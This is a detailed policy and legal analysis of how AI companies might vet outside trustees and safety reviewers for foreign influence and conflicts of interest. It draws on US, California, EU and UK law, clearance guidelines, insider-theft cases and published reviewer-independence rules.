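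A company may have to pay for a mistake in a background check even if the mistake does no harm. Tina Parsonage applied to Wal-Mart in 2018, passed the background check and got the job. She later sued because the company's 14-page disclosure form had listed six agencies instead of naming the one it would use. The California Court of Appeal, in *Parsonage v. Wal-Mart Associates, Inc.* (2026), held that an applicant in her position can recover $10,000 without showing any injury beyond the violation itself. Duane Morris' *No Actual Harm Required* (2026) describes a case in which the court reached the same result for tenants whom a landlord had accepted. In April, the California Supreme Court declined to review the Wal-Mart decision, although two justices voted to hear it. A frontier AI company can easily afford $10,000 and the other side's legal fees, but a lawsuit from its own safety reviewer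 would be embarrassing.

It is unclear whether the act covers trustees. Its definition of employment purposes closely follows the federal one, and it defines a "consumer" as someone who has applied for employment, insurance or a home. A trustee who accepted an invitation may have applied for none of these. But if a trustee's role is not employment, the company may have no right to commission the report, because the act limits that right to a short list of purposes. Under section 1786.12, the agency could still supply a report if the trustee instructed it to in writing. The company should therefore get the trustee's signature under either interpretation.

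A company that does its own background search has fewer duties than one that uses an agency. Under section 1786.53, it must give the person copies of any public records it finds, such as convictions, lawsuits and tax liens, within seven days. People can waive this right, but the company must still give them the copies if it acts against them because of the records. The section does not cover the company's own interviews or its analysis of foreign ties.

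The California Consumer Privacy Act may cover background files that a company compiles in-house. Since 2023 it has given contractors and directors who live in California, as well as employees, the right to see and correct personal data that large businesses hold about them. The act has exceptions, but a company should not assume that an in-house file will stay secret.

### Does the right to a copy block counterintelligence?

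Companies looking for foreign agents have good reason to dislike these rules, because they can alert a suspect. If a screening firm learns that a candidate regularly meets someone it believes to be a foreign intelligence officer, the candidate, and perhaps the officer, would learn from a copy of the report that the firm knew about the meetings.

In *Written Testimony* to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Lyons (2026) argued that California's act prevents such checks in practice, because companies should not share a counterintelligence assessment with the person it concerns. Tom Lyons is a former CIA officer who co-founded the 2430 Group, which works with companies against economic espionage. He asked Congress to override the act with federal law and to give technology companies federal authority to check employees for foreign influence.

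Lyons is right about the risk of a tip-off, but "prevents" is too strong. Section 1786.10 lets an agency keep its confidential sources secret unless the person sues, but the person can still see what they said. The notice and copying rules do not apply when an employer commissions a report because it suspects misconduct. A company can also use its own analysts, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both hired former intelligence staff who could do this work. The act is a bigger obstacle for a smaller company that has to buy the whole assessment from an outside firm.

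Preempting California's law alone would not solve the problem. Congress would also have to change the federal act's requirement that the company give someone a copy of an agency's report before rejecting them because of it.

Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel made a more limited proposal in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, published by Just Security in July 2026. They suggested overriding only the relevant procedural requirements, and only for defined sensitive AI roles. They also suggested an alternative without preemption, in which the government would keep the sensitive information and send the company a recommendation about access. A presidential memorandum from June already lists personnel vetting among the things agencies may help AI companies with.

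The limited version seems better, because the tip-off problem arises in few checks and the right to a copy is useful in many. However, both proposals concern employees, so if Congress enacted either without mentioning overseers, a company could end up with more freedom to investigate its engineers than to investigate its trustees.

One reason to let people see their reports is that the reports can contain errors. Parsonage alleged that Wal-Mart's report wrongly described two charges and a conviction as involving a commercial vehicle, which could have alarmed a stricter employer. She said the form had not identified the agency, so she lost the chance to call it and correct the mistake. California's legislature passed the act in 1975 partly to give people a way to check and dispute such reports. This right matters more when the false-positive rate is high, as it was in the New Jersey study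 of people with criminal records.

Overseers also need the right because the company choosing them may want to keep out a harsh critic. It could cite "security concerns", and a critic who never sees the file can't show that the concern was invented or trivial. But a real foreign agent could use the same right to learn what the company knows. A sensible compromise is to show people the facts against them before a decision, but withhold the names of sources and the analysts' reasoning. If even the facts would reveal an investigation, the case probably belongs with the government.

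### Lie-detector tests

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring, requesting or suggesting that an employee or applicant take a lie-detector test. It exempts tests that the federal government gives to staff and consultants of certain defence and intelligence contractors, but this exemption does not let an AI company run its own tests. California also forbids employers to demand such tests as a condition of employment.

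The federal polygraph act does not define "employee", and a court might well decide that it does not cover a trustee or independent adviser. A company would still gain little from giving them polygraph tests. In a 2003 report, the US National Research Council considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 people that included 10 spies. A test set to catch eight of the spies would also flag about 1,600 innocent people.

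### Discrimination by race, origin and citizenship

American discrimination laws differ in both the traits and the relationships they cover:

| Law | What it forbids | Does it protect an overseer who is not an employee? |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 | Employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin | Usually not |
| Section 1981, from the Civil Rights Act of 1866 | Racial discrimination in making and enforcing contracts | Yes, if there is a contract or a lost chance of one |
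| Immigration and Nationality Act | Discrimination by citizenship status in hiring and firing, against US citizens, refugees and some others | Probably not |
| Section 51.5 of California's Civil Code | Refusal by a business to contract with someone because of race, national origin, citizenship or other listed traits | Yes, if the person is in California |

Section 1981 is the most important of these for a reviewer who works as a contractor. The Supreme Court held in 1987 that the statute covers discrimination based on ancestry or ethnic characteristics, so a company that turned away a contractor for having Chinese parents could be liable. The contractor would have to show that the company would have decided differently without the discrimination. An unpaid trustee would first have to identify a contract, perhaps the letter of appointment.

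In *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973), the Supreme Court held that Title VII does not prohibit discrimination by citizenship unless it is a cover for discrimination by national origin. Federal courts disagree about how far section 1981 restricts private companies that choose by citizenship. The Immigration and Nationality Act restricts distinctions by citizenship but allows those that a law, regulation or government contract requires. A company's private security policy does not qualify for that exception or for Title VII's exemption for jobs under a government security programme.

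These laws allow a company to ask all its overseers whether a foreign government pays them. Asking only those with foreign surnames would risk a lawsuit and would miss others who take such payments.

### Criminal records in Europe and Britain

Article 10 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation allows organisations to process data about criminal convictions and offences only under official control, or where EU or national law authorises it with safeguards. The rule is not limited to employment. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which Endemol Shine Finland, a television production company, had orally asked a Finnish court about a contestant's criminal record. The judges held that even a spoken answer counted as processing, and that courts could not give such information to people who had not shown a specific interest in it. American screeners are used to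 much more open court records.

National rules also vary. In the Netherlands, a government office judges whether a person's record is relevant to the role before deciding whether to issue a certificate of conduct. The organisation sees the certificate but not the record.

Britain kept Article 10 after leaving the EU, and its Data Protection Act 2018 lists the conditions under which an organisation may handle criminal data. They include the person's freely given consent and, in some circumstances, the prevention of unlawful acts. The rules cover allegations as well as convictions, so they apply to a folder of news stories about a suspected fraud. The act also makes it a crime to force people to request their own police records and hand them over, and it explicitly protects people providing services under contract as well as job applicants and employees.

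### A California company and a London trustee

Suppose a California AI company invites a retired British diplomat to become a trustee. The diplomat lives in London, once spent five years in Washington, and would receive a small fee but take no instructions from management.

The company hires a California agency to search American records from the Washington years. It sends the diplomat a one-page disclosure naming the agency, then a separate form on which the diplomat authorises the search and gives written instructions for the report. The diplomat might not count as a "consumer" under California's act, but living abroad is not clearly disqualifying, since the definition refers only to a "natural individual" who has applied for one of the listed purposes. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes a June 2026 ruling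 on a similar question. A federal judge let California discrimination claims proceed against the software company Workday because it allegedly designs and operates its screening tools from California. That case concerns a different law, but a lawyer for the diplomat could make a similar argument.

For British records, the diplomat applies for a basic certificate from the Disclosure and Barring Service, the agency that issues criminal record checks in England and Wales. The certificate shows only "unspent" convictions, those that a person must still disclose under British law. The company reads the certificate, notes the result and does not keep a copy. It should not ask the diplomat for a full police file. Forcing people to hand over such files can be a criminal offence, and although the offence might not cover a trustee, the company has no good reason to take that risk.

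British data protection law covers a London firm that the company hires to search the news or interview former colleagues. It would probably also cover the company's own searches if the company's London office took part. It might cover them if the company subscribed to ongoing alerts, because the law can apply to a foreign organisation that monitors the behaviour of people in Britain. The London firm would also need a lawful way to send its findings to California, such as a contract with approved data protection terms.

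Questions about foreign ties also need care, because Britain's Equality Act 2010 treats nationality as part of race and so covers the citizenship distinctions that Title VII leaves out. Besides employees, the Act protects some office-holders, but only those who work under another person's direction, which a truly independent trustee does not. It also allows proportionate action to safeguard national security. The company could avoid most of this uncertainty by asking the diplomat the same questions about foreign payments and obligations that it asks its American trustees.

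The hardest case would be a former colleague telling an interviewer, in confidence, that the diplomat had stayed unusually close to an official at a foreign embassy. British law exempts confidential references from a person's right to see their data, and the exemption expressly covers appointments to an office, so the London firm could arguably withhold the whole remark. If the California agency had conducted the interview and California's act applied, the diplomat could read the allegation but would have to go to court to learn who made it. The company should decide which firm will conduct the interviews before they begin, and tell the former colleague how much the diplomat may eventually see.

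## How can a company screen for foreign influence?

Citizenship is a poor guide to the ties that expose a person to foreign influence, although companies are tempted to screen for it because it is easy to look up. An American professor with no foreign relatives may get half their research budget from a foreign ministry. Someone with Chinese citizenship who left China at eighteen may have no close contacts or assets there that the state could use.

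The US government has several sets of rules for finding such ties. An AI company could copy parts of each, but it would have to adapt them because officials wrote them for government staff, foreign buyers of American arms and university scientists.

### Nationality is a separate question

Nationality still has some value as evidence. Two prominent insider cases at American AI companies, those of Linwei Ding at Google and Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI, both involve foreign nationals, and a government can usually put more pressure on someone whose parents live under its control. But many people in the industry hold the same passports and have done nothing wrong, so nationality can't identify the few who pose a risk. It is more useful to ask where someone's close relatives live and who employs them, which also covers an American-born engineer whose spouse's family lives in Moscow.

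A company may also have to ask about citizenship to comply with US export rules, which treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States as exporting it to that person's country. Khawam and Schnabel point out in Just Security that testing whether a model can help with biological or cyber attacks could release controlled information to the tester. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide, even for its own foreign staff. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

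A reviewer's citizenship can therefore decide whether the company needs an export licence. The company should have its export lawyers settle that question separately and keep the answer out of the file on whether the reviewer is vulnerable to foreign pressure.

### The guidelines for security clearances

US agencies decide who may see classified information by applying the 13 guidelines in the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), usually called SEAD-4. (The Security Executive Agent is the Director of National Intelligence.) Guideline B, on foreign influence, covers nine conditions that may disqualify someone:

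- contact with a relative, friend or associate who lives in a foreign country or is its citizen, if the contact creates a heightened risk of pressure or exploitation
- connections to a foreign person, group or government that could give someone a motive to hand over protected information
- failure to report such connections when the rules require it
- counterintelligence information suggesting that the person's access would be too risky
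- sharing a home with someone of any citizenship, if the relationship creates a heightened risk of pressure
- substantial business, financial or property interests abroad, or in a foreign-owned business, that could expose the person to influence
- unauthorised association with a known or suspected member of a foreign intelligence service
- signs that people from a foreign country are trying to make the person easier to exploit later
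- conduct, especially while abroad, that leaves the person open to pressure

None of these disqualifies anyone automatically. An adjudicator can set a concern aside if the relative's country and job make a conflict of loyalties unlikely, if contact is casual and rare, or if foreign property is too modest or routine to give anyone leverage. Deep ties to the United States, official approval for the contact, and a record of promptly reporting approaches and threats all count in the person's favour. An adjudicator probably wouldn't worry about an aunt in Shanghai who gets a card each New Year, but would need to look more closely at a brother who works for a Chinese ministry and calls every week.

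Guideline C, on foreign preference, concerns people who have acted as though they favoured another country over the United States. It covers:

- acquiring another citizenship
- concealing a foreign passport or identity card
- entering or leaving the United States without a US passport
- taking a job with a foreign government or army, or otherwise serving foreign interests that conflict with US security
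- using a foreign citizenship to protect money or business abroad in violation of US law
- acting to give up US citizenship

Dual citizenship alone does not disqualify anyone. It helps if the person got the second citizenship by birth or through their parents, is willing to renounce it, or used its rights only before becoming American, or if the other country poses little risk.

An AI company could adopt most of Guideline B but should probably not adopt most of Guideline C. A retired British diplomat who becomes a trustee has spent a career putting Britain first, but that doesn't give the company a reason to expect a leak. The useful part of Guideline C is the question about work for a foreign state.

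The company would also need a different rule for close cases from the one agencies use, which is to resolve any doubt in favour of national security. If a company resolved every doubt against the overseer, it could reject a critic on very weak grounds.

### The "substantive contacts" test

A shorter test comes from section 126.18 of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the US rules on arms exports, titled *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees* (eCFR). It applies to foreign organisations that receive unclassified American defence equipment or technical data and employ people with other nationalities. Such an organisation can either rely on security clearances from its own government or screen those employees for "substantive contacts" with restricted countries and have them sign a confidentiality agreement.

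The section treats these as substantive contacts:

- regular travel to such a country
- recent or continuing contact with its agents, brokers or nationals
- continued demonstrated allegiance to it
- business relationships with people from it
- keeping a home there
- a salary or other continuing payment from it
- any other act that suggests the person might divert the material

Nationality alone does not bar anyone. But if an employee has substantive contacts with people from certain countries, including China and Iran, the organisation must presume a risk unless the State Department decides otherwise. It must also keep its screening records for five years.

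The section governs other organisations' employees, so a California AI company would be copying this test by analogy. The list would fit on a one-page form, and most people could answer it without help. However, the line about contact with nationals is too broad to copy. Read literally, it covers anyone who phones a parent in Beijing or shares an office with a Chinese colleague. SEAD-4 has a better rule, under which a personal contact matters only if it creates a heightened risk.

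### The matrices that research funders use

Agencies that pay for university research have a problem closer to an AI company's, because they mostly screen academics with jobs elsewhere. In 2021 a presidential memorandum directed them to protect research from foreign interference. Several agencies responded by drawing up matrices, tables that match each kind of tie with a response. The matrix that the Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, uses for research grants has four factors:

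| Factor | Rules out the grant | Requires safeguards, if within the past five years |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign talent programmes | Current participation in a "malign" programme | Signs of participation in one, or a co-author who takes part in one |
| Funding sources | Nothing | Money from China, North Korea, Russia or Iran, or from a "foreign entity of concern" |
| Patents | Nothing | Filing a patent on US-funded research first in one of those countries, or first in any other foreign country without disclosing it; sharing a patent with someone from a blacklisted organisation |
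| Entity lists | Working on the project with an organisation on any of 13 US government blacklists, or funding one | Affiliation with such an organisation, or a co-author who has one |

A talent programme offers researchers money, posts or honours in return for work that benefits the sponsoring country. Congress defined malign talent programmes in 2022. Under that definition, the sponsor must be a country of concern, an organisation based in one, or an institution or programme on a US list. The programme must also impose terms such as requiring participants to pass on private information, recruit others, hide the arrangement or sign a contract that is almost impossible to leave. Co-authorship can trigger safeguards, but officials should not reject a proposal because of it.

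The National Science Foundation uses a narrower scheme, called TRUST. According to Georgia Tech's *Foreign Collaboration Risk Matrices for Federal Agencies* (2025), reviewers check whether applicants have current posts with, or research support from, parties that the US government has blacklisted, and whether they belong to malign talent programmes or failed to disclose any posts or funding. Reviewers also consider whether the research has foreseeable national security uses, but they ignore co-authorship. The foundation began with quantum research and planned to extend the scheme from 2025. The National Institutes of Health also concentrates on talent programmes and undisclosed ties.

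These funders pay close attention to money and concealment, and an AI company should do the same. It would also need to check family and travel, which the defence matrix leaves out. Leaving them out may make sense for grants, because scientists normally publish the research the matrix covers, but an overseer may read findings that are never published.

The company should also avoid relying on lists of countries. Prosecutors allege that Alfozan had contacts with the Saudi royal family, but Saudi Arabia is not among the four countries in the defence matrix or restricted under the arms rules. It would be better to ask everyone whether any foreign government pays them or could pressure them, and to follow up more closely if the country has a record of stealing technology.

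### A screening from start to finish

Suppose an AI company wants a Canadian biologist at an American university to review the biological weapons section of a Risk Report. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that most employees need only a check of their status and government lists, while people who run weapons-related tests need a review of their substantive contacts. The biologist would read about such tests in detail, so the fuller review seems right.

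The company starts with a form covering the past five years. It asks about:

- research funding and other income from abroad
- foreign posts, including honorary and unpaid ones
- talent-programme contracts, with copies, since a participant may not notice an improper term
- regular foreign travel, and any travel that someone else paid for
- close relatives who work for a foreign state or live where one could threaten them

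The biologist declares a Canadian grant, a sister who manages a hotel in Dubai, and two summers teaching in Shanghai.

Someone then compares the form with public records. *DARPA Fundamental Research Risk-Based Security Reviews Policy and Process* (Watkins, 2024) describes how DARPA, the US military's research agency, does this. Staff compare an applicant's form line by line with every public CV and biography they can find, and note the differences. They search publication databases for co-authors, funders and affiliations, and patent databases for filings abroad. Every applicant gets an initial check. If the agency is likely to fund the person, staff also look for ties the form left out, including on saved copies of foreign web pages. For the invented biologist, a saved page shows a visiting professorship in Shanghai that ran until last year and is not on the form.

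The omission may be innocent. Watkins describes a researcher who could not list everything because the form had a page limit. An interviewer therefore asks the biologist for a full account of the Shanghai connection before bringing up the web page. The interviewer then asks what the post paid, what it required, and whether anyone there has shown an interest in AI. The biologist says the university renewed the title without asking and never paid for it, and produces an email that supports this. If an outside agency did the search, California law may entitle the biologist to a copy of its report.

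The company now has to clear the person, add safeguards or refuse. DARPA's safeguards include:

- having the researcher correct the form and certify it
- proof that the researcher has left a foreign post
- regular security briefings
- more frequent reports on jobs and money
- a conflict-of-interest plan written for that person
- keeping the researcher away from part of the work

DARPA has kept people with much stronger ties than the biologist's. Watkins describes two researchers who each had several current affiliations with organisations connected to the Chinese government. One was also receiving money from such organisations, and the other had taken part in foreign talent programmes. In both cases the programme manager wanted to keep the researcher, and the researcher's institution agreed to require its approval before any new foreign collaboration. One institution also agreed to review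 its researcher's existing collaborations every quarter.

The AI company could ask the biologist to give up the Shanghai title in writing and then go ahead. If the title had come with pay and a duty to share results, the company should at least withhold the methods. It could also offer the biologist a different section, since Anthropic's policy already allows dividing a report among reviewers. Rejecting the biologist outright makes sense if they lied about something important or still have secret obligations to a foreign state.

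After they start, overseers should report new foreign funding before accepting it, just as they would a new job. A reviewer on a 30-day assignment may need only one more declaration at the end, while a trustee could update theirs every quarter.

People are unlikely to report an approach if they expect to lose their role for doing so. Under SEAD-4, when a concern comes up about someone who already has access, adjudicators are to consider whether the person volunteered the information and answered questions truthfully. An AI company should promise in writing to do the same, because an overseer whose cousin has just been visited by the security police may have only a few days to decide whether to tell anyone.

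### What a private firm cannot see

The biologist's email could be a forgery, and the company could not check the university's payments. A private firm cannot search intelligence files, foreign bank accounts, border records or private messages. It also usually cannot find out whether someone has threatened a person's relatives. It can get almost no counterintelligence information, which is one of the nine conditions in Guideline B.

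The firm therefore depends on what people disclose and what others have put online. This works fairly well with honest people and careless liars, but a trained agent would probably submit a disclosure form that matched their public record.

Government agencies could fill some of these gaps, but a company can't count on them for a warning. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). Defense One also reported that the White House had told national security agencies to help protect advanced AI but had not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one it ordered for quantum research.

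### Would screening have caught Linwei Ding?

Ding joined Google in May 2019 and worked on software for its AI data centres. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets for the benefit of two Chinese companies. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) gives the prosecution's account of when each warning sign appeared:

| Date | What Ding did | Who could have seen it |
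|---|---|---|
| May 2022 to May 2023 | Copied Google material into Apple Notes, made PDFs and uploaded more than 1,000 files to a personal account | Google, in its network logs, although the method helped Ding avoid immediate detection |
| June 2022 | Received an offer of about $14,800 a month to be chief technology officer of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up | Ding and Rongshu |
| October 2022 to March 2023 | Stayed in China and met investors for Rongshu | The investors and border officials, and Google if Ding reported working there |
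| By 30 May 2023 | Founded Zhisuan, an AI company in Shanghai, and applied to a start-up programme | The programme, and probably anyone who searched Chinese company records |
| 24 November 2023 | Presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing | Everyone at the conference |
| 2 December 2023 | Uploaded more files from China to a second account | Google, which detected it within days |
| 4, 6 and 8 December 2023 | Had a colleague scan his badge so that he seemed to be in the office | The colleague, and Google's cameras |
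| 14 December 2023 | Booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January | The airline |

A check when Google hired Ding would probably have found nothing, since all these signs date from at least three years later. Asking him about talent programmes would not have helped much either. He prepared an application to one only in December 2023, so he could truthfully have answered no until his last weeks at Google.

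Asking every year about outside jobs would have been more useful. Ding never told Google about either company, even though his contract barred competing work, so he would presumably have lied on a form too. But a screener can check for that kind of lie. From mid-2023, a search of Chinese company records for his name in Chinese characters might have turned up Zhisuan. A search of US sanctions lists would not have worked, because the State Department sanctioned Ding's business network only in October 2026, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported.

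Google had its best chance to find Ding's earlier uploads on 8 December 2023, when an investigator asked him about the new ones. Ding said he had wanted evidence of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Three weeks later, Google learned of the Beijing presentation, then searched his earlier network activity and found the other uploads, nine days before his flight. They were already in the logs on 8 December, so a full search that day might well have found them. An AI company could run the same search on an embedded evaluator who uses its laptops, but it would have no such logs for a trustee who reads a printed report at home.

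It is less clear that Ding was an agent of the Chinese state. In August 2026 the trial judge threw out seven convictions for economic espionage, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit China's government. Seven convictions for trade-secret theft still stand, and Ding is appealing. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. A professional spy would presumably have left fewer signs. The clearest sign was Ding's second job at a competing company, a conflict of interest that Google could have asked about without mentioning China.

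In the OpenAI case, where the charges are still unproven, the company could have detected only some of the alleged signs. Alfozan also appeared as a partner at Raed Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in the Middle East and North Africa, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *FBI Arrests Saudi OpenAI Employee For Planting Recording Device In Conference Room* (2026). Such a partnership is worth asking about, though it does not show that a government was involved. Moon's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026) reported that prosecutors also allege Alfozan uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones. OpenAI might have been able to detect the uploads. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026) reported an allegation that a Saudi military official bought the tickets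 on which Alfozan's wife and infant son left the country in October, but OpenAI could hardly have known who paid for them.

### Most alarms will be false

If real cases are rare, even a good screening method will mostly flag innocent people. Suppose a company screens 1,000 candidates, one of whom is compromised. Suppose also that its method flags 80 per cent of compromised people and 5 per cent of innocent ones. (All these numbers are invented.)

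Expected detections: 1 × 0.80 = 0.8

Expected false alarms: 999 × 0.05 ≈ 50

A flagged candidate would then have about a one in 63 chance of being compromised, up from one in 1,000 before the screening. A candidate who passed would have about a one in 4,700 chance. The result is therefore informative, but a flag alone is a poor reason to refuse anyone.

Following up with interviews and document checks helps a lot. Suppose this second step clears nine in ten of the innocent people the method flagged, but also wrongly clears one in ten of the compromised people it flagged. About five innocent people and an expected 0.72 compromised people would remain under suspicion, so a person still under suspicion would have about a one in eight chance of being compromised.

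The National Research Council's 2003 polygraph example assumed the same share of spies and the same detection rate as the company's case. But its hypothetical test flagged about 16 per cent of innocent people, so it raised 200 false alarms for each spy caught, compared with about 62 for the company. A stricter threshold cut the false alarms from about 1,600 to about 40, but the test then missed eight of the ten spies. A company makes the same trade-off when it decides how small a foreign tie is worth following up.

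An AI company might have only 20 outside overseers. With the first set of invented rates, it would have a 64 per cent chance of flagging at least one innocent overseer, but only a 2 per cent chance of having a compromised one. The true share of compromised overseers could be higher, because a foreign service might target such a small and well-informed group. If one overseer in 50 were compromised, about a quarter of flags would be correct.

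DARPA's results give some idea of how often a real review raises concerns. Watkins reported 370 results for October 2022 to December 2023, and 39 of them led the agency to suggest, recommend or require safeguards. In 2024, up to a briefing that August, 4 out of 223 did. DARPA did not prohibit anyone in either period. The drop may partly reflect new rules, because a defence-wide matrix replaced the agency's own in October 2023, according to DARPA (2025). Many of the ties were presumably real and DARPA had to decide whether they mattered, so these figures are not error rates.

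AI companies do not seem to publish comparable figures. None of the nine that Senators Grassley and Banks asked about personnel vetting appears to have made its answer public. A useful answer would include how many people the company screened, how many it flagged and what it did about them. It would also cover ties to countries other than China, since prosecutors later alleged Saudi contacts at OpenAI.

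## Which ties to the company or its rivals should disqualify?

Anthropic's test for outside reviewers is unusually detailed for the industry, but it omits work for a competitor, which was Linwei Ding's conflict of interest at Google. Most other published rules for AI reviewers also leave out ties to rivals, even though several OpenAI directors have had such ties.

### Anthropic's test, clause by clause

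In section 3.6.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic says it wants external reviewers who have expertise in testing models for dangerous behaviour, incentives to be candid, and no conflicts of interest "with respect to Anthropic". The section also gives a minimum list of ties that are always too close.

The policy bars the reviewing organisation, anyone who conducts the review and anyone above them in their organisation from having a financial interest in Anthropic. It doesn't define a financial interest, which leaves open how to treat funds, grants and fees.

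The same people may not have a family or romantic relationship with anyone at Anthropic, or share a home with them. The rule covers everyone at Anthropic but only these three kinds of relationship. Read literally, it disqualifies a reviewer whose cousin works in Anthropic's sales team but allows one whose best friend runs the team under review. It also allows a reviewer whose former spouse or old business partner works at Anthropic.

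The reporting-chain rule covers ties held by the superiors of the staff doing an evaluation, but not ties held by their peers, even those at the next desk. If an evaluator's chief executive is married to an Anthropic engineer, the evaluator can't solve the problem by sending different staff, because they all report to the chief executive. It is unclear whether the chain includes a nonprofit's board, to which its chief executive reports.

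The requirement for candour covers dependence on AI companies' business. Anthropic cites teams "whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies" as an example of whom to avoid. "Entirely" is a weak standard, since an evaluator with one small grant from elsewhere could say it does not apply.

The minimum also leaves out past and future jobs at Anthropic itself. Someone who left the company last month and sold their shares would pass, as would someone with a job interview there next week. Whoever applies the general requirement to have no conflicts should reject both, but will do so only if they look beyond the minimum.

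Anthropic has not changed these criteria since introducing them in version 3.0 in February 2026, but it has changed the approval process. Under version 3.0, the company would choose reviewers in consultation with its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). Since version 3.2, issued in April, the trustees have had to approve the choice. In version 3.4, Anthropic also confirmed that reviewers can split a Risk Report, so someone with a conflict over one section could still review another.

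The criteria cover only people who formally review Risk Reports. They leave out embedded evaluators, advisers who comment on drafts, and the third party that checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its own procedures.

### Rivals are missing from the list

Anthropic's minimum lists no ties to rival developers. The sentence about dependence mentions "similar companies", but it addresses reviewers who want to please the whole industry rather than those who favour a competitor.

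A strict reader could still find a ban on rival ties in the policy. Someone paid by OpenAI arguably has a conflict "with respect to Anthropic", because OpenAI gains if Anthropic does badly. The policy's summary of plans for models that can automate research also promises review by a party that is "expert, experienced, credible, candid and disinterested", and a rival's consultant is hardly disinterested. But according to a footnote, this summary adds no separate commitments. Anthropic would do better to name rival ties explicitly, since it already redacts evidence from METR's public reports on the grounds that the evidence could speed up other developers.

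### What other rules require

OpenAI has published less about its rules. In January 2024, Wired reported that OpenAI had declined to share its conflict-of-interest policy, although it had said in tax filings that the public could ask for it. That March, OpenAI announced that it had strengthened the policy, but did not include the text in the announcement.

OpenAI has taken two steps to separate safety decisions from its management. Sam Altman sat on the Safety and Security Committee when OpenAI created it in May 2024, but left when it became a committee of outside directors that September. Under commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, the committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the for-profit business's. Neither step deals with ties to rivals. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, co-founded Gray Swan AI, a security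 company whose tests Anthropic has used on its models. Adam D'Angelo, one of the committee's first members, runs Quora, whose Poe app offers models from OpenAI and its competitors. These ties may be harmless, but outsiders can't tell how OpenAI handles them.

From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the similar laws in California and New York have no such requirement. A developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. This ban covers a case that Anthropic's list leaves out, in which the AI company has invested in its reviewer. The developer can pay the auditor, but not on terms that depend on what the audit finds.

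The Illinois General Assembly chose disclosure for personal ties. The audit report must name the people involved, describe how the auditor manages conflicts, and list any conflicts those people have. The developer then publishes the report with redactions. Since the state's act doesn't limit these conflicts to ties with the developer under audit, an auditor who used to work for a rival should probably declare that job. But the act doesn't define a conflict of interest, so auditors may disagree about what to list.

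The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, treats dependence more broadly. Under its glossary, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, an independent evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer or its "subsidiaries or associates". The evaluator must also reach its conclusions free of the developer's control, partly through "suitable conflict of interest policies". The word "associates" may cover some rivals. Microsoft, which signed the code, held about 27 per cent of OpenAI's for-profit business after the October 2025 restructuring, so an evaluator that depended on OpenAI might not count as independent of Microsoft.

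The code also has an exemption that could weaken its independence rule. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a developer can go without external evaluators if it can't secure any after reasonable efforts, or if a comparable model has already proved safe. A developer that applied a very strict conflict test could rule out every candidate and then say none was available.

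The most detailed proposal comes from Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They recommend that:

- lead auditors hold no direct stake in the company they audit
- audit firms avoid relying heavily on one client, and keep audits separate from consulting
- people wait before moving between AI companies and auditors, in either direction
- a public register list auditors' affiliations and financial stakes

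They also make an exception because the field is small. If a long waiting period would exclude too many experts, someone who recently left a frontier AI company could work on a narrow technical question under a lead auditor. This is the only one of these documents that sets out a way to use recent employees of AI companies, including rivals. Several of its authors work for METR and Apollo Research, which could be auditors under the scheme, so they have an interest in how strict the rules are.

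The industry's own guidance is the loosest. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes practices at members of the Frontier Model Forum, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. It lists "independence of judgment" among the features of a good assessment but sets no test for it. It also says that a company's own staff can carry out some open-ended assessments if they are independent enough of the teams that ran the original tests. Brundage and colleagues reject this for audits because they don't think an internal team can give outsiders credible assurance.

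| Rule or proposal | Ties to the developer that disqualify | Ties to rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Financial interest; family, romantic or household ties | None named |
| Illinois General Assembly | Financial interest in either direction | None named, but auditors must report their staff's conflicts |
| EU code of practice | Financial, operational or management dependence | None named, but "associates" may include some |
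| Brundage and colleagues | Direct financial stake, for lead auditors | Waiting periods or limited roles for recent AI company staff |
| Frontier Model Forum | None named | None named |

### How a rival tie can do harm

An overseer with ties to a rival could pass on what they learn or let the tie affect their judgement. The direction of any bias is hard to predict. A reviewer who hopes to work for OpenAI might exaggerate the dangers of an Anthropic model to slow its release, or play them down to make it easier for OpenAI to release a similar one. If the tie is to the company under review, readers can at least guess that the bias favours the company.

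The problem is worst when Anthropic defends a model partly by pointing to the risks that competitors already pose. Anthropic must then describe how its capabilities and safeguards compare with theirs, and a trustee with a stake in a competitor might have to approve claims about that company.

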